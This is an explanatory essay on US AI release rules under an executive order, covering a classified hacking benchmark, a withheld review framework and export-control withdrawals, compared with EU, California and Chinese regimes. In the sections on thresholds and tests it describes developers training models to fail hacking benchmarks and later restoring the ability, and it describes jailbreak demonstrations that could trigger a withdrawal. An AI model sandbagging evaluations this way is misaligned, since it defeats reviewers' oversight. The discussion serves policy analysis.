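# Do predictable AI release rules help adversaries plan, and who benefits from predictability?

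## What AI release rules are, and which of them are public

A release regime is the set of company and government rules and practices that determine who may use a newly trained, powerful AI model, from what date and on what conditions. For years, companies decided this alone. Governments now share in the decision. China and the European Union do so by regulation, California by statute, and the United States, from June 2026, through an executive order and a review framework that the White House has kept from the public.

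Regimes differ in how strict and how predictable they are. Predictability is how well an outsider can foresee, from public information, whether and how the government will act on a model. A hospital's IT team might want to know when it will get a model that can find security holes in its software, and a start-up might want to know whether the model its product runs on will still be on sale next month. An adversary (a state, criminal group or individual who would use a model, or knowledge of the rules, to do harm) can read the same public information, which is why people disagree about whether governments should publish release rules at all.

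### The five parts of a release regime

"The rules" is too coarse a unit for that dispute, because a government can publish some of them and lock up the rest. A regime that covers everything has five parts:

- The coverage threshold is the line above which a model falls under the rules. Legislators have mostly drawn it in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, which a developer can work out in advance. The alternative is measured capability, such as success at breaking into test networks, and nobody knows that figure until there is a model to measure.
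- The review clock is the time a reviewer may hold the model before the developer is free to release it.
- The tests are the tasks that reviewers set the model, together with the scores that count as worrying.
- The early-access list names the people and organisations who get the model before everyone else.
- The consequences are what follows a bad result: a delay, a narrower release, extra safeguards, or the withdrawal of a model already on sale.

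Keeping one part of a release rule secret can make another part of little use. For example, a 30-day clock does little for a developer who can't tell whether its model is over the threshold. Publishing the threshold also helps little if nobody knows what happens to models that exceed it.

### Weights, stages and software flaws

How much a release rule can achieve depends on where the model's weights are. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. The developer of a closed model keeps them on servers it controls and sells access, so it can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or switch the model off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Once people have copies, neither the developer nor a government can recall them, and users can train the safeguards out. A government that wants to restrict an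 open-weight model therefore has to act before release, but it can still restrict a closed model afterward.

Staged release falls between full release and none. The developer gives one group of users access, watches what happens, and then gives access to a larger group. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, publishing its four sizes one after another between February and November. Today the stages are usually groups of customers. If the early group consists of defenders, people who find and fix weaknesses or protect systems, the period before general release is a defender-first window.

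That window matters most for models that find software flaws, the kind the US rules are about. Such a model reads a program's code, looks for a mistake (say, a missing check on the length of incoming data), and writes an input that triggers it, to confirm that it is real. A defender uses this result to write a patch, then runs the same input again to test the patch. An attacker uses the result to break in. Both need to find and confirm the flaw first, so a model that gets better at this helps both. Afterwards the defender has much more to do, since every operator of the software must install the patch, while the attacker needs only one who has not. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares such models to the sensors, lasers and avionics that exporting states already treat as having both civilian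 and military uses.

### Executive Order 14409

The American regime of 2026 grew out of one such model, Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April and which was much better at hacking than earlier systems. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which anyone can read in the Federal Register (2026). Much of the order concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3 deals with release, and it gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things.

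They were to build a classified benchmarking process that would measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service, makes that decision after consulting other officials. Hacking ability is the only capability the order requires them to measure, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

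The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer could use it to ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and to work with officials on choosing the "trusted partners" who get it early. An earlier, unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

The 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though press accounts usually describe them as running up to the model's release. The order sets no length for the defender-first window that follows, when partners have the model and the public does not. So outsiders can learn only the length of the government's own head start from the Federal Register.

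The order specifies almost no consequences. It has no provision for a model that alarms its reviewers, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. When the order came out, the White House emphasized in a statement carried by PBS that it was not overseeing all new models, since that would chill free speech and innovation. PBS also quoted Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about how models would be chosen for scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service similarly observed in July that the order left its central term undefined, and that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out or if the criteria were too narrow.

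### From the June withdrawal to the December deadlines

On 12 June, ten days after the signing and with the framework still unwritten, the Commerce Department instead applied export controls, which normally govern sales of sensitive technology abroad, to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to take both off the market, even for American customers, and they returned on 1 July. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its evaluations, which had been one of the few official sources of information about the test results.

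OpenAI announced the next new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. At the government's request, it opened the model only to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

Adam Conner sets out this sequence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center is a liberal think tank that opposes the administration, and Conner's claim that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic is an inference about motive. But the dates and OpenAI's own statement support much of his argument without that inference. OpenAI in practice asked for the government's permission,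 and waited for it, three weeks after an order that ruled out licensing. Conner also grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The White House finished its AI framework on time. On Monday 3 August an official confirmed that it was complete but would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the text with a group of companies, and companies that were not invited learned nothing. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that only participating companies would get the details.

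Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, requested the framework under the federal Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. A first batch of 132 pages came within two weeks. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, found nearly everything of substance blacked out. About all he could report was the names of two officials who had taken part in the correspondence.

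The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, which covered the text of the framework, the terms for joining a federal clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal basis for all of it. On 30 October the government refused that request too, withholding in full the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. The fullest account of the letter is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal itself.

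While the lawsuit ran, the administration publicly opened a second track. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with four safety commitments and no dates. A task force to oversee AI policy followed on 4 October, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Deadlines followed on 3 December, after the task force met the signatories. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

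*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes the controls as a way to ensure that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. These are the most predictable commitments in the American regime, but none of them governs when a model may go on sale.

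### What exactly is secret

Only parts of the framework are classified, although people on both sides of the argument say that "the framework is classified".

Under the order, the tests are classified. Axios reports that the threshold is also classified, but that officials can share it with developers and researchers as they see fit. A company that takes part may therefore know whether its model is above or below the threshold, while its competitors and customers do not.

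The order does not classify the framework, the document that sets out how review works. When Axios asked about it in August, the White House official implied that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But by the end of October, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court index, the government was citing Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act as its first ground for withholding a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. That exemption protects only records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Either someone has classified at least part of the document, or the government is claiming more than the exemption allows. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on this by early November.

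The government gives a further reason for keeping the early-access list secret, arguing that the names on it come from confidential customer lists. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest of these messages is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview and five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving names before they had a completed procedure for doing so.

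Some of the framework has leaked through people briefed at the White House meetings, who outlined it to Axios for *Scoop*. By their account, it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It also states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees may use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies share the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form rather than early versions.

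This account is second-hand and anonymous, but nobody has contradicted it. Excluding open models leaves a large gap in a framework designed around hacking. An open-weight model that could find the same flaws as Mythos would face no review, even though an open-weight release is the only kind that a later order could not undo. It is still unknown whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments on their own initiative.

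### Regimes that publish their rules

Secrecy on this scale is unusual. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria listed in an annex. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, then evaluate the model, test it against attack and report serious incidents. The developer does not need permission to release the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market.

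California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The state does not review models before release, and the developers choose their own tests.

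In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The threshold depends on the type of service and includes no compute figure. A published technical standard describes the tests in detail, including a bank of at least 2,000 questions and a required pass rate of 90 per cent on sampled answers. Regulators do not publish the questions they put to a model themselves, and the filing rules set no deadline for giving the developer an answer. Most of the standard concerns political and other unlawful content, so it offers little guidance on how a government might publish a test of a model's hacking ability.

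The large developers have their own rules, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These name the capabilities that trigger extra safeguards. The companies usually publish test results when they release a model, but hold back the most hazardous test material. A developer can rewrite its framework at any time, which limits how much outsiders can rely on it.

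| Part of the regime | United States (federal) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | China's filing system | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | Classified | Public, with some discretion | Public | Public | Public, in terms of capability |
| Review clock | Public for the government's 30 days; unstated after that | No pre-release approval | No pre-release approval | Review required, no fixed date | Usually none |
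| Tests | Classified | Duty public, developer chooses tests | Developer chooses and describes tests | Standard public, regulators' own questions not | Outline and results mostly public |
| Early-access list | Withheld | None | None | None | Sometimes public |
| Consequences | Not in the order; framework withheld | Public | Public | Public | Public in outline |

The comparison slightly favors the European Union and California. They have no early-access list or secret hacking test to withhold, because they don't decide who gets a model first and they leave testing to developers. A government that took on those tasks would face the same choices as the United States. But every regime in the table needs a coverage threshold and consequences, and only the United States has no public rule for either.

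## The case for keeping release rules from adversaries

If developers and foreign intelligence officers know that reviewers may hold a model for 30 days, both can plan around the delay. The objection to publishing release rules is that an adversary can learn from them which models, dates and targets the government has left open, and that the government can't easily change a rule once companies have built their schedules around it.

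Officials can't take back a document once they publish it, so in a new regime they have some reason to wait until they know which details are sensitive. Details that are harmless alone can also be useful together, which intelligence agencies call the mosaic effect. For example, an attacker learns little from the length of a review alone, but can combine it with the starting date and the names of the early users to get a timetable and a list of targets.

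Adversaries differ in what they could do with knowledge of release rules. A rival state may have its own AI developers, its own spies, and a stock of unpatched software flaws. A criminal group mostly buys its tools and targets whoever is easiest to rob. An individual uses whatever is on sale or free to download.

### Staying under the coverage threshold

A developer who knows a rule's threshold can stop just short of it. If the threshold is set in training compute, this takes only arithmetic, and chip makers have designed products to published export limits in much the same way. Staying below a threshold for measured capability takes more work. Suppose a rule covers any model that can break into at least 60 of 100 test networks. A developer could stop training at 58, or train the model to refuse some of the tasks and restore the ability in an update after release, which would give customers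 a stronger model than any the reviewers had considered.

Most developers who did this would be in a hurry rather than hostile, but adversaries would benefit. A criminal group that can't build a frontier model can still buy access to one, and it would want the most capable model that no reviewer has examined. A public threshold narrows that search. Leaks have already narrowed it, since Semafor cites a Politico report that the White House's vetting would exempt cheaper AI software. A rival state has less use for the threshold because its own developers are outside the American scheme.

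*Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, describes another way to avoid the rules. It points out that the order provides for government access only to models that a developer plans to release. Companies use their newest models internally first, and in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of anything the public could use. A company could avoid review by altering such a model slightly or saying it didn't intend to release that version. The institute proposes that developers disclose any model, at any stage of development, that matches or beats the company's own best on the classified benchmark. It believes developers could not game that threshold.

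Secrecy gives limited protection against gaming, because officials may share the classified threshold with developers, the only people able to build a model just under it. The scheme is also voluntary, at least on paper, so a developer determined to avoid review could decline to take part. Secrecy mainly keeps the threshold from buyers.

### Timing an operation to the review clock

A rival state with a stock of unpatched software flaws has to worry that a new model will find them. The flaws start to lose their value once defenders get the model, so a state that knew the date would use its best ones before then. A criminal group would rather wait for general release, when it gets the same model as everyone else and many operators still haven't installed the patches for flaws that early users found.

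Attackers would need a date for either plan, but the order gives only the length of the review. Outsiders don't know when a developer hands over a model, so they can't work out when the 30 days end. However, developers often reveal the later stages themselves. When OpenAI announced its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, any attacker could tell that a few partners had the model and that a wider release would probably follow, and keeping the length of the review secret would not have hidden this.

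The end of the review is more sensitive. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that government testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and that even agreed fixes take time to roll out. It is unclear what happens if the 30 days run out first. If the government published a rule for that case, such as automatic release on day 31, an adversary would know that the problems hardest to fix were likely to reach the market with the model, and roughly when. This is an argument for keeping the rule secret, though it assumes that officials have one.

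### Learning from the tests

The objection is most convincing when applied to the tests. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order at length but grants that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. If a public test contained forty tasks on web servers and none on factory controllers, a rival state would learn that American reviewers might miss a model's skill at attacking factories, as well as something about what the NSA considers difficult.

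Public tests also become less informative as developers train on them, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because the questions have spread across the internet. The score then measures memory more than skill. On a hacking test, developers may instead be tempted to aim for a low score, since a high one brings a review. A developer who had the tasks could train a model to fail them while keeping its ability on everything else, and reviewers would then learn little about the model from its score.

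If a government published a hacking benchmark in full, adversaries could also use it to train their models. Developers improve models by giving them tasks, checking automatically whether they succeeded, and reinforcing whatever worked. A good hacking benchmark contains realistic break-in tasks with automatic checks, so it is suited to this kind of training. Few criminal groups could afford to use it that way, but a rival state's laboratories could.

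These are reasons to withhold the tasks, the scoring code and any result that exposes a blind spot. They are much weaker reasons to withhold a general description of what the test measures, which the order already gives in the phrase "advanced cyber capabilities". Hickok complains that the secrecy excludes too many people. Without a security clearance, developers' own staff and the security teams at companies that run critical infrastructure may not learn how a model scored.

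### Targeting the organisations with early access

An organisation on the early-access list has a model that the adversary can't yet buy and, after a few weeks of using it, a record of the flaws in its own systems, some of them still unfixed. An intruder who stole one employee's login might get both, and a rival state is the most likely to try. The America First Policy Institute worries about foreign theft and sabotage at AI companies, and about insiders who might misuse a model on a foreign government's behalf. Many early users will be easier to break into than an AI company, so the worry applies at least as much to them.

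The list would also show who isn't on it. If a criminal group knew which regional banks had the new model, it could attack the others without having to spy on any of them. Of the five parts of a regime, this is the one where publication most clearly helps an adversary with few resources. The harm comes from publishing the names, though, since a rule such as "large operators of power grids may apply" reveals very little about which operators have applied and which of those were accepted.

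### Foreseeing the consequences

A government that announces what it will respond to also reveals what it will tolerate. If officials announced that they would withdraw a model when someone bypassed all its safeguards, but not when someone bypassed only a few, a criminal group with a partial bypass could build its business on that model, fairly confident that it would stay on sale. Individuals who misuse commercial models would benefit in the same way.

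A rival state might deliberately trigger a model's withdrawal. According to the America First Policy Institute, the export controls of 12 June followed a demonstration that users could jailbreak Anthropic's models, or get them to ignore their safeguards. In response to the ban on use by foreign persons, Anthropic cut off even its trusted partners. The Commerce Department let selected partners back in on 26 June. Defenders who had relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws therefore had to do without it for two weeks. A state that knew exactly what kind of demonstration would lead to a withdrawal could arrange such a demonstration shortly before an attack.

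The institute's account does not suggest that a foreign state was behind the June demonstration. The case still gives officials a reason to be vague about what triggers a withdrawal, though anyone who followed the news that month now has a fair idea. Adversaries can also read what the order rules out, including in its clause on mandatory licensing, which Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the most important in the order.

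### The government's own head start

Another argument for secrecy is that the United States could benefit from using a model before anyone else has it. In his Semafor column, Reed Albergotti writes that the real use of the framework is to give the government a head start on what is coming. He says this could be valuable for both attack and defence, and is "something you'd want to keep private anyway". *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, collects reactions to the order for the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank. Contributor Jen Roberts expects the United States to gain an offensive cyber advantage, while Safa Shahwan Edwards cautions that access to frontier models is not the same as the capacity to use them.

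An intelligence agency with 30 days' sole use of a model could search foreign systems for flaws. Each flaw is useful for spying only until someone patches it, so the agency would want to hide what it had found. It would also want to hide the date it received the model, because a rival that knew the date could spend the month searching its own systems with the best model it had.

So the findings and the date need protection, but there is less reason to protect the rules governing the exchange. A rival can already read in the order that the government wants models up to 30 days early, and gains little more from learning which office decides that a model is covered or what confidentiality terms the developer signs.

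Albergotti doesn't defend full secrecy either. He points out that there are no secret methods for approving medicines or secret safety tests for cars, and that hiding the whole process "does not inspire confidence". He thinks the science of testing these models is too young for the government to have a mature system to hide. If he is right, the framework would be of little use to an adversary who obtained it, and reading it would do little to reassure the public.

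The America First Policy Institute makes the fullest case for strong national-security powers over releases. It praises the June export controls and expects the government to use such powers again, chiefly to keep advanced hacking ability from China. Yet it asks for clarity. It wants the agencies to state that internal models count, the president to require companies to hand those models over, or regular reports, perhaps monthly, on what the models can do.

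The institute also published a gap in the controls. It reported that the Commerce Department's leaked letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that a successor to Mythos had reportedly finished training in late June with no controls on it. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to choose what to steal. The institute evidently judged that publicity would do more to close the gap than to help a thief, and people who favor publishing release rules make the same judgment.

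### Which adversaries secrecy keeps out

A rival state could do the most with the rules, and it is also the hardest adversary to keep them from. In early August a White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among those at the meeting on 4 August, along with various smaller companies. A rival state needs a source at only one of them. If the rules are secret, the state still has to make some effort to get them, and it can't be sure that its copy is complete or current.

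Criminal groups and individuals seldom have such sources, so secrecy works better against them, but they would have little use for most of the framework. They would gain from the names of early users and, to a lesser degree, the threshold. The case for secrecy is therefore strong for the names and the test material, where a leak would do real harm. It is much weaker for the procedures, which a rival state could probably obtain and a criminal group has little reason to want.

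### What the administration has said

It would be natural to assume that the administration withheld the framework for the reasons above. Its public statements don't establish that.

In June, CAISI was told to stop publishing its evaluations while the administration put the executive order into effect. The pause came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The White House told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

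When Axios reported in August that the framework would stay private, the White House declined to comment. Forlini wrote that it was unclear whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside researchers, or something else. Chris McGuire, who works on China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. The secrecy would presumably be aimed at China, so if the reason were obvious to specialists, McGuire should have seen it.

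By 30 October the government had given its reason in a letter to Protect Democracy. According to Bot Mutiny, it wrote that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". An agency must make a claim like this to withhold classified records, because expected damage is part of the legal test for classifying them. In Bot Mutiny's account, the government didn't explain in the letter who would use the seven-page framework or how.

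The letter also gives reasons that have little to do with adversaries: the confidentiality of customer lists, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. Fear of adversaries is one of several official reasons, and the detailed argument about adversaries comes mostly from people outside the government.

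### Secret tests, secret rules and unpredictable decisions

Arguments about the framework tend to conflate three claims: that the government should keep its tests secret, that it should keep its rules secret, and that its decisions should be hard to predict. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they don't justify secret rules or unpredictable decisions.

A government could in principle publish the rules for a hacking test while keeping the tasks secret, just as a driving examiner doesn't reveal the route in advance but anyone can look up the standard for passing and the penalty for driving without a licence. To justify hiding the rules as well, it would have to show that an adversary could use the rules alone to do harm, and that this harm outweighs what defenders and builders lose by not knowing them. Carvão (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model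 To Washington*, shows that one can support pre-release reviews without accepting secret rules. He considers hacking ability the best reason for testing models before release and wants Congress to protect trade secrets, but he also wants it to define which models fall under review, set the timelines, and require public reporting at "an appropriate level of abstraction".

Decisions can also be unpredictable when the rules are public. Export-control regulations are public, and on 12 June the classified benchmark was still weeks from its deadline. Yet Fable 5 was withdrawn only days after Anthropic put it on sale, and the company is unlikely to have done that if it had expected the order. Conversely, a company that has read the secret framework may be able to predict its own review quite well, while its customers can't.

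A government might be unpredictable on purpose, as a tax office is when it varies whose returns it audits. Whether that helps against an attacker who watches and adapts is a question for game theory. A government might also be unpredictable because it hasn't settled on a policy. When Trump shelved an earlier draft of the order, a Lawfare commentary observed that the objection was less to coercion than to the government "having any settled role at all". Leicht's *Locked Down* attributes that summer's restrictions to innocuous decisions by the labs and "mad executive scrambles", rather than to malice or cunning. Such decisions may well confuse an adversary, but they also confuse the software vendor waiting to hear when it will get the model, and nobody weighed those effects against each other when making them.

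## The case for publishing the rules while keeping the tests secret

Developers can't follow a release rule they haven't seen, and people outside the government can't check whether officials are following a rule that hasn't been published. Most people who want the American framework published make one of these two arguments. Few of them also want the hacking tests published, so they disagree with the defenders of secrecy less than the public debate suggests.

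### The rule-of-law argument

Soon after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, the Cato Institute published an essay accusing the administration of breaching three principles of the rule of law. Publicity requires that people affected by a rule know what it is, and prospectivity requires that they know it beforehand, so that they can adjust what they do. Legality limits officials to the powers they clearly have. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller had argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a system which fails completely on publicity or prospectivity is not a legal system at all, because law works by giving people rules they can follow.

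The June withdrawal did poorly on all three. The public heard about it from Anthropic, not the government. A few scholars had warned that officials might use export controls to block access to a model, but the AI companies had not planned for it. It was also doubtful that the controls applied, because Congress and the agencies designed them for transfers of fixed information between known parties, whereas a model produces new output for anyone who asks. The essay adds that like cases should be treated alike. If hacking ability justified the restriction, other developers with similar models should have received letters too.

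The White House could answer that these principles apply to binding rules, and its framework is voluntary. The order also doesn't require anyone to publish the framework, as Axios pointed out in August. A later Cato Institute commentary, written after Fable 5 came back on sale, argues that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, which makes the scheme a disguised licensing system. Cato opposes open licensing too, but the commentary considers it better in some respects. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and allow appeals, and a developer in the AI scheme can't count on any of these. The prediction of retaliation rests mostly on one case, but a developer with a billion-dollar model to sell may not want to take the risk.

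The government could also say that it has told the participating companies, and that only they need to know. That meets the demand for publicity only if everyone affected takes part. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, or what would follow if they did. The participants still lacked definitions of two central terms, so they may have been told the rules but had little idea in advance how they would apply.

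Published rules also help people who don't have to follow them. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI rules, compares the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Londoño (2026) similarly argues in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that a government checks a developer's safety claims to give everyone else a second opinion, which is worth little if nobody knows who gave it or what they looked at. He also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage once the government had approved the model.

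Secret rules leave room for worse suspicions. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports the allegation that the framework could be a cover for corruption. Nobody has produced evidence of that, but an honest official cannot easily disprove it while the rules stay hidden.

### Who wants the rules published

These critics agree on little else. The Center for American Progress, on the left, wants Congress to hold hearings and pass a law with clear processes and requirements. On the right, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* credits the administration with good intentions but objects that only a handful of large companies will learn the standards. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, wrote to ask for clear rules in place of "constantly changing dictates".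 Chris McGuire, the China specialist, objects to rules that are both secret and voluntary.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's policy, while ARI, in the same article, worried that the companies would escape real scrutiny. Both were talking about the same document, which neither had been able to read. Publishing it would settle at least part of their disagreement.

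The largest developers have also asked for defined rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, hoped the framework would bring "defined criteria, timelines, and a process", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further two days before the June order, calling for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research. After the order, Anthropic still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a transparent process set out in statute.

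In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, urged the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role and took the threat of foreign theft and sabotage seriously. But CAISI had published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, including their security weaknesses, and American businesses could use these to avoid unsafe products. Publishing them hurt a foreign competitor and helped defenders. Keeping every test finding secret for fear of adversaries would mean withholding evaluations like these.

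Most of the critics who address the tests directly accept some secrecy. Londoño wants evaluators to use narrow restrictions to withhold anything that would help an attacker, but to publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, which discussed the earlier draft of the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) conceded that a classified benchmark would let officials favor some companies over others. They thought this risk was worth accepting because the alternative was government access through back channels with no stable rules.

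Hickok understands why the exploits must stay secret, but she objects to the standard being classified and to the NSA controlling it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge instead. The compromise also doesn't settle what "criteria" means. It could be a sentence about the kind of hacking that matters or a full scoring guide, which would help an attacker much more.

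### De Mooy's five questions

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to draw that line. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. She judges the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about its coverage, duration, access, appeals and public reporting.

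To make clear which models are covered, she would publish the categories of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and the steps the NSA director follows to reach a decision. Technical details of the benchmark would stay classified. A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the model will need a review. She doesn't think a compute threshold is enough to determine this, because developers can structure training to stay under it, better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and later training that uses little compute can add abilities without exceeding it. She would use the threshold as a first screen, along with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for major changes after training, and let officials update the criteria.

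The order's "up to 30 days" leaves the length of a review less certain than it looks. As De Mooy notes, it was unclear in the case of GPT-5.6 when the clock started, what would justify an extension and what would happen at the end. She would publish a maximum period and a default: if time runs out, the developer may release the model. To restrict it for longer, the government would have to name a legal power and state its basis. Every review would end in one of five ways, with written reasons:

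- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length while officials gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

One objection to this proposal is that, with a known default, adversaries would know when a model with unsolved problems was about to reach the market. The objection can be partly answered. Officials could still stop the release on day 30, so an attacker couldn't rely on the default. The attacker would also need to know that the model had unsolved problems, and De Mooy would keep technical findings classified. The default would take away the government's ability to hold a model indefinitely by doing nothing.

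De Mooy considers access to early models the least examined part of the process and potentially the most important. When she wrote in August, roughly 100 organisations had access, and there was no published rule for joining them. She asks for the eligibility criteria but not the organisations' names.

A developer that disagrees with a decision would get the evidence, the reasoning and the standard applied, with narrow redactions for national security. It would also be told how to get the restriction lifted, and it could appeal to a different authority. Most of this information could go to the developer alone. The public would need to know only that the right exists and how it works, so this demand carries less security risk than most of her others. It may require more staff time than most, since officials would have to write decisions that another body could review.

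Finally, De Mooy would have the government report each year how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Congress would get an unclassified summary, and the public would hear promptly about any restriction. Reviewers who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the scheme's authority unless Congress renewed it. She would classify specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

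That last line may need an exception. With only a few dozen reviews a year, an outsider could often match an entry in the statistics to a named model. This would seldom matter in an annual report, because the model would usually be on sale by then. A prompt notice is riskier, since a foreign intelligence service could learn from it that a developer has a model worth stealing. For an unreleased model, the government could publish the fact of the restriction and its legal basis, and delay the name. When the government pulls a model that customers already use, as it did in June, they find out within minutes anyway.

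Carvão proposes an act of Congress that would create much the same division, with an unclassified governance framework alongside the secret benchmark. De Mooy's standards could also be an executive document. Officials could update that faster than a statute as models change, but they could also rewrite or ignore it more easily, so a statute would give outsiders more to rely on.

### Published criteria for early access

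De Mooy asks for access criteria without drafting them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy memo from October, does. It would leave the benchmark classified and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, publish the qualifications for a trusted partner after public comment. An applicant would need to:

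- show a record of protecting critical infrastructure and a specific use for the model
- be secure enough to protect its access
- offer a public security benefit in proportion to the commercial advantage it gains
- log its use and accept responsibility for it

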